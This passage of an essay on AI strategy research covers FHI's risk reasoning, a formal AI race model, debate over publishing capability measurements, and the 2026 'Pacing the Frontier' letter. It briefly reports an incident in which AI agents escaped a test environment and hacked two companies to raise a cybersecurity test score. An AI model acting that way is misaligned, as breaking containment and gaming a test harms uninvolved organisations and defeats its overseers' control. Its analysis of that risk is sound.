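METR can report that a model completed a dangerous task, and Epoch can report how fast training compute is growing, but somebody else has to decide whether either result matters more than a new pathogen, or whether slowing AI down would help. Much of strategy research lies outside measurement. A career guide from AI Safety Fundamentals, a training program, written around 2022, lists eight approaches to strategy research, ordered roughly from empirical to conceptual. The single-service organizations mainly took on two, monitoring current developments and forecasting technical advances. The other six are studying historical precedents, checking whether proposals are feasible, thinking through scenarios just before major advances, estimating how likely various catastrophes are, forming an overall plan, and looking for large considerations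 that everyone has missed.

### Questions that measurements leave open

FHI's researchers tried to compare very different dangers. Sandberg describes a study in which Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used fossil evidence to limit how likely natural hazards are to wipe out humanity in a given year. A rough version of the argument starts from the fact that our species is about 200,000 years old. If the yearly chance of natural extinction were one in 10,000, the chance of lasting this long would be

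(1 − 1/10,000)^200,000 ≈ 2 × 10^−9,

or about two in a billion. The natural risk is therefore almost certainly much lower, which makes a strong case that people are now a bigger danger to humanity than nature is. A philanthropist choosing between asteroids and AI can use that conclusion, and no test of an AI model could supply it.

The problem with the argument is that nobody would be here to make it if humanity had died out. FHI's researchers had studied this problem and used the term "anthropic shadow" for the way some catastrophes look rarer than they are because the worst cases leave no observers. Strategists call this kind of point a "crucial consideration", an idea that could overturn a plan that otherwise looks sound.

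Another came from work by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Sandberg on whether particle accelerators could destroy the planet. When a calculated risk is tiny, the chance that the calculation is wrong can matter more than its result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that physicists calculate a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious error, and that the risk in those cases is one in 10,000. The total risk is

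(0.999 × 10^−9) + (0.001 × 10^−4) ≈ 10^−7,

about a hundred times the calculated figure. Redoing the physics to get an even smaller first term would barely change the total. The same reasoning applies to an AI company that calls its model safe because the model failed every dangerous test.

Generalists could also ask whether a goal that most people in the field favored was good at all, as Bostrom did with openness.

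### Two years to learn breadth

This work needs people who can move between fields, and FHI had trouble finding them. According to Sandberg, its staff often thought job candidates were too narrowly focused and not interested enough in connecting their research with other people's. In response, FHI started the Research Scholars Programme in 2018, which let promising young researchers spend two years at the institute, learning from the people there and contributing to their work. FHI also began funding doctoral students that year. They came from nearly every division of the university and studied subjects including law, clinical medicine and zoology.

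The AI Safety Fundamentals guide notes that the scholars program was not taking applicants. GovAI's fellowships now train far more people, but each lasts three months, which is long enough for one project but probably too short to learn several fields. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, Muehlhauser recommended that most people who wanted to do strategy research spend much longer studying many relevant subjects, discussing the issues in depth with veterans, and working in a key government or a leading AI company, ideally both. FHI had combined the study and discussion in one building, and companies and governments can still provide the work experience.

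### A model of the race to build AI

An eight-page FHI report shows what this kind of research could contribute. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can move faster by neglecting safety. They wanted to know what makes such a race more dangerous. The model works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. When *µ* is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
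2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds its AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level.

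Take two teams with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 3, and suppose at first that neither knows anyone's capability, including its own. If both are completely safe, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/3. But it also adds a risk *ε* of disaster to the half of cases it would have won anyway, which lowers its chance of winning safely by *ε*/2. The loss is larger than the gain, so both teams stay completely safe and the probability of disaster is zero.

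Next, suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. A team with a capability of 2 or more stays completely safe, while a weaker one takes a risk by setting *s* = *c*/2. A disaster can happen only if the winner is weak, so both teams must be weak. The probability of disaster is 4/27, or about 15 percent.

Finally, suppose both teams know each other's capability, and the stronger team leads by *Δ*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the other team can overtake it by going just below *s* − *Δ*. With *e* = 1, losing is worth nothing to the second team, so it will try this as long as *s* − *Δ* is above zero. A leader ahead by less than 1 can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to *s* = *Δ*, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety. With a lead of 0.2, the leader runs an 80 percent risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is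 8/27, or about 30 percent.

The formulas give these probabilities of disaster for three cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 3 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. Sharing information can be safer than letting each team know only its own strength, as the last row shows, but only when enmity is low and skill counts for little. Armstrong and colleagues expected readers to find it intuitive that fiercer competition raises the risk, but they called the effect of information surprising. They also thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to the situation in the first column, because nobody knew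 how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work.

### Whether publishing capability measurements is safe

Measurement has been moving developers out of that first column. A company learns how strong it is by testing its own models, and how strong its rivals are from published results. If the first row of the table described the real world, each of these steps would make a disaster more likely, and organizations that publish measurements to reduce risk would be increasing it.

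An ordinary test score measures a finished model, so it only imperfectly measures *c*, a team's ability to build the next one. METR has since come closer to measuring *c* itself. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a METR report from November 2026 on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz, a blogger, regretted that Anthropic had redacted part of the report. The race model suggests a reason to welcome some redactions, if they keep rivals from learning exactly how close the race is.

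There are two good reasons not to apply the model so directly. First, AI companies can already use one another's released models and hire one another's staff, so competitors may learn little from a public test, though outsiders learn much more. Second, the model assumes that every team knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting corners. Real developers don't, and they may slow down if a test reveals an unexpected danger, a benefit the model can't account for.

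Readers raised other objections in *AI arms race*, a LessWrong discussion. One thought that an AI might need some safety features to work in the real world at all, in which case developers would gain less by skimping on them. The same reader proposed adding a government regulator to the model. A regulator would change the value of information considerably, because it can't restrain a dangerous project it doesn't know about.

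Armstrong and colleagues knew the model was simple, and suggested versions with uncertain information or a race that unfolds over time. They also noted that secrecy can undermine the trust teams need to reach an agreement. Developers who agree to slow down must be able to check that the others are doing so. The same measurement could therefore make an unrestrained race more dangerous and make an agreement to end it possible. Whether publication is safe depends partly on whether developers are racing without restraint or working toward an agreement, and capability data alone isn't enough to determine that.

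Evaluators can also take a middle course and publish less than they see. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, let the companies approve which of their secrets it could disclose, and then wrote a public report. Companies have ordinary commercial reasons to want such terms, so the arrangement doesn't show that anyone had the race model in mind.

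### How the speed of AI became a public question

In 2021, veterans of the field could not agree whether faster or slower AI progress was safer. Five years later, people at AI companies asked the US government a version of that question.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying after the accident that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

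A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary.

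The signers included Jack Clark, who in 2021 had urged governments to measure AI, and Dean Ball, the skeptic of regulation who had helped write one of the polls on SB 1047. Ball had since become OpenAI's head of strategic futures. By one count on the day of publication, about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3 percent at OpenAI and 2 percent at Google.

It is easier to agree on building the ability to slow down than on slowing down. In the earlier invented example, slowing AI down lowers or raises the risk by two percentage points, depending on which frame is right, so somebody who gives the caution frame a 40 percent chance expects an immediate slowdown to raise it by 0.4 points. Now suppose that this person can wait for evidence that supports the correct frame 75 percent of the time, and slow down only if it supports caution. The expected reduction in risk is

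(0.4 × 0.75 × 2) − (0.6 × 0.25 × 2) = 0.3 points.

An opponent of slowing down today could therefore reasonably sign the letter. But the option's value depends on how good the evidence is. If the evidence were no better than a coin toss, using it this way would raise the risk by 0.2 points. Some critics also feared how governments would use such tools, and Mowshowitz reports that they warned of international tyranny.

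Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than the letter. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. It proposed three steps: outside evaluators with ongoing access to each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI without people), and pacing the frontier as a whole.

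*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The first three principles mostly call for work that organizations such as METR already do, but the last two require someone to decide what pace is too fast.

### What earlier strategy research contributed

The signers' main worry, that nobody can risk slowing down alone, is close to the subject of *Racing to the Precipice*, but the resemblance is weak evidence of influence. Axios compared the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard game theory puzzle much older than FHI, and anyone at a company with aggressive rivals can notice the problem without reading a technical report.

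At the time, people mostly gave recent events and new data as their reasons. The letter's signers wrote that they were building on "work already underway to monitor frontier model releases". Anthropic supported the letter, citing its own research on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and because the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do.

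Amodei also dismissed the earlier debate, writing that slowing down had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compared such work to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks extra time is valuable now because current models offer so much to study, and that another year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, strategists who tried to settle the question in 2021 were too early, because the answer depended on what researchers could do with the time.

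But Amodei's position also contains both frames that Karnofsky had described. Amodei wants to slow down so that safety work can keep up, which is the caution frame. He rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, which is the competition frame. Karnofsky works at Anthropic, where Amodei is chief executive, so Amodei could easily have heard these ideas from him, but he could also easily have reached them himself.

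The veterans still seem to disagree on some points despite the letter's shared wording. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that "emerging risks" could mean a model that hacks other companies or machines that replace humanity. He also doubted that security measures or oversight would help much against a self-improving superintelligence. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought this was the right choice because it let people with different views sign. The letter therefore shows agreement that governments may need to act, but less about which danger they should prepare for, a question strategy researchers had not resolved before it became urgent.

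### The return of open-ended strategy research

New work on broad questions appeared in 2025, mostly outside the old university institutes. Jan Kulveit, formerly of FHI, was the lead author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, published that January. The paper argued that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and customers. If AI systems took over those roles, institutions would have less reason to look after human interests, even if every system did what its owner wanted. Testing whether a model tries to escape would miss this danger, so the argument is a good example of a possible crucial consideration.

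Forethought, a research non-profit in Oxford, covers a range of subjects similar to FHI's. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by its researchers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines what would happen if AI packed a century of technological progress into a decade. It considers problems such as seizures of power, the rights of digital minds and claims to resources in space. Tom Davidson, who had built a model of AI takeoff with Epoch's help, joined Forethought and studied how a small group could use AI to carry out a coup.

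The most widely read work was probably "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his co-authors described month by month how AI systems might automate AI research and become superintelligent. The scenario has two endings, one in which the leading company keeps racing and one in which it slows down. Because the scenario had dates, readers could compare it with later measurements. According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration that METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the scenario's timeline. METR's data gave the strategists a reason to revise their scenario, so in this case measurement informed strategy rather than replacing it.

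Kokotajlo and co-authors later wrote "AI 2040: Plan A", with a supplement that compares possible plans. As part of that research, he estimated the probability of each of five broad outcomes. Mowshowitz reports that Kokotajlo made these estimates more optimistic after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Kokotajlo stressed that the estimates were guesses and that his co-authors had different ones.

General policy researchers have taken up such questions too. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, by Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, considers how seriously to take recursive self-improvement and whether it justifies slowing AI down. So the question can be studied outside a generalist group with FHI's freedom.

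Geoffrey Irving's experience in the British government is weaker evidence of a revival. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving recalls that when he started at the AI Security Institute in 2024, about 80 percent of his technical advising was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the time he announced his departure, about 20 percent was on a narrow subject, alignment, and 80 percent was "broad," meaning that it covered most of the institute's research teams, with a focus on catastrophic risk. The broad work had included AI timelines, but also statistics and the details of testing. Irving had also been promoted from research director to chief scientist, which would probably have broadened his work anyway.

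When Irving left DeepMind, he believed that most of the safety work he would have wanted to do belonged inside AI companies rather than in independent research. He later called this "a bad take". Companies are the best place for some experiments, but he thinks that this advantage, along with their culture and some groupthink, leads their safety teams to pursue a fairly narrow set of strategies. If he is right, moving into AI companies tended to narrow the thinking even of strategists who kept working on strategy.

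### How METR and Epoch have broadened

METR still tests what models can do, but says it has more recently researched whether AI agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether anyone could detect and contain those actions. Its *November 2025 progress report* listed METR's three main lines of work as capabilities, risk assessment and monitoring. Its *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whole companies on a schedule that did not depend on their product releases. In September 2026, METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident and wider patterns in the risks from AI agents.

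In August 2026, METR reported about $71 million in new commitments over six months, roughly four times its share of the 2024 Audacious grant. Part of the money will pay for tracking recursive self-improvement and investigating AI incidents.

One likely reason for the change is that the original product has become harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. When a model can do almost everything on a test, its score gives little indication of how much more it can do, so testers have to look at other evidence, such as the developer's safeguards.

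METR has also hired strategists. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 forecast gave Epoch one of its first subjects, is now on its technical staff. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause. She added that a naive extrapolation implied superintelligence within a year. Cotra had not worked on the report and wrote in a personal capacity, so METR could publish the measurement without endorsing her forecast.

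METR has become a broader service but not a generalist strategy group. Its work is still organized around whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their systems. METR doesn't compare that danger with pandemics or coups, or ask what a good future would look like if developers kept control.

Epoch has broadened in a different direction, adding model evaluations and polls to its databases. In 2025 it also published GATE, an economic model that connects investment in AI with automation and growth. GATE is targeted strategy research, but Epoch still leaves others to judge whether faster growth would be good.

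### The case that little was lost

A skeptic can argue that the field lost very little when the generalist groups shrank. The research Muehlhauser found most informative was mostly concrete work on timelines, computing and semiconductors. AI Safety Fundamentals reached a similar view of the field's successes since 2015. Its examples included CSET's work on the semiconductor supply chain and Open Philanthropy's research on timelines, and both organizations outlived FHI. It also listed increasingly detailed governance proposals and, as a smaller success, research on takeoff speeds.

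The field was also small. The guide quotes one expert's estimate that all multi-person organizations together had fewer than 20 people working full-time on big-picture AI strategy. A field that small could noticeably weaken after a few departures and recover after a few hires. By 2025, Forethought and the AI Futures Project were doing big-picture strategy work, with far more capable AI systems to reason about.

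This argument is fairly strong for AI strategy and weaker for the rest of what FHI did. Most of the revived work starts from AI, so it is less helpful for choosing between AI and an unrelated danger. A list of successes also favors research that adds a fact or a proposal over research that stops a bad plan, because nobody sees the harm the plan would have done.

The interruption probably did the most harm between 2022 and 2024, when FHI was winding down and its successors had not yet appeared. Governments then wrote the first compute thresholds, AI companies adopted their first policies based on test results, and METR began working out what it should publish. No known mistake from that period can be traced to a shortage of strategists. But the race model had raised a direct question about publishing capability measurements nine years before Epoch and ARC Evals began, and neither group's launch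 announcement or early home page answered it.
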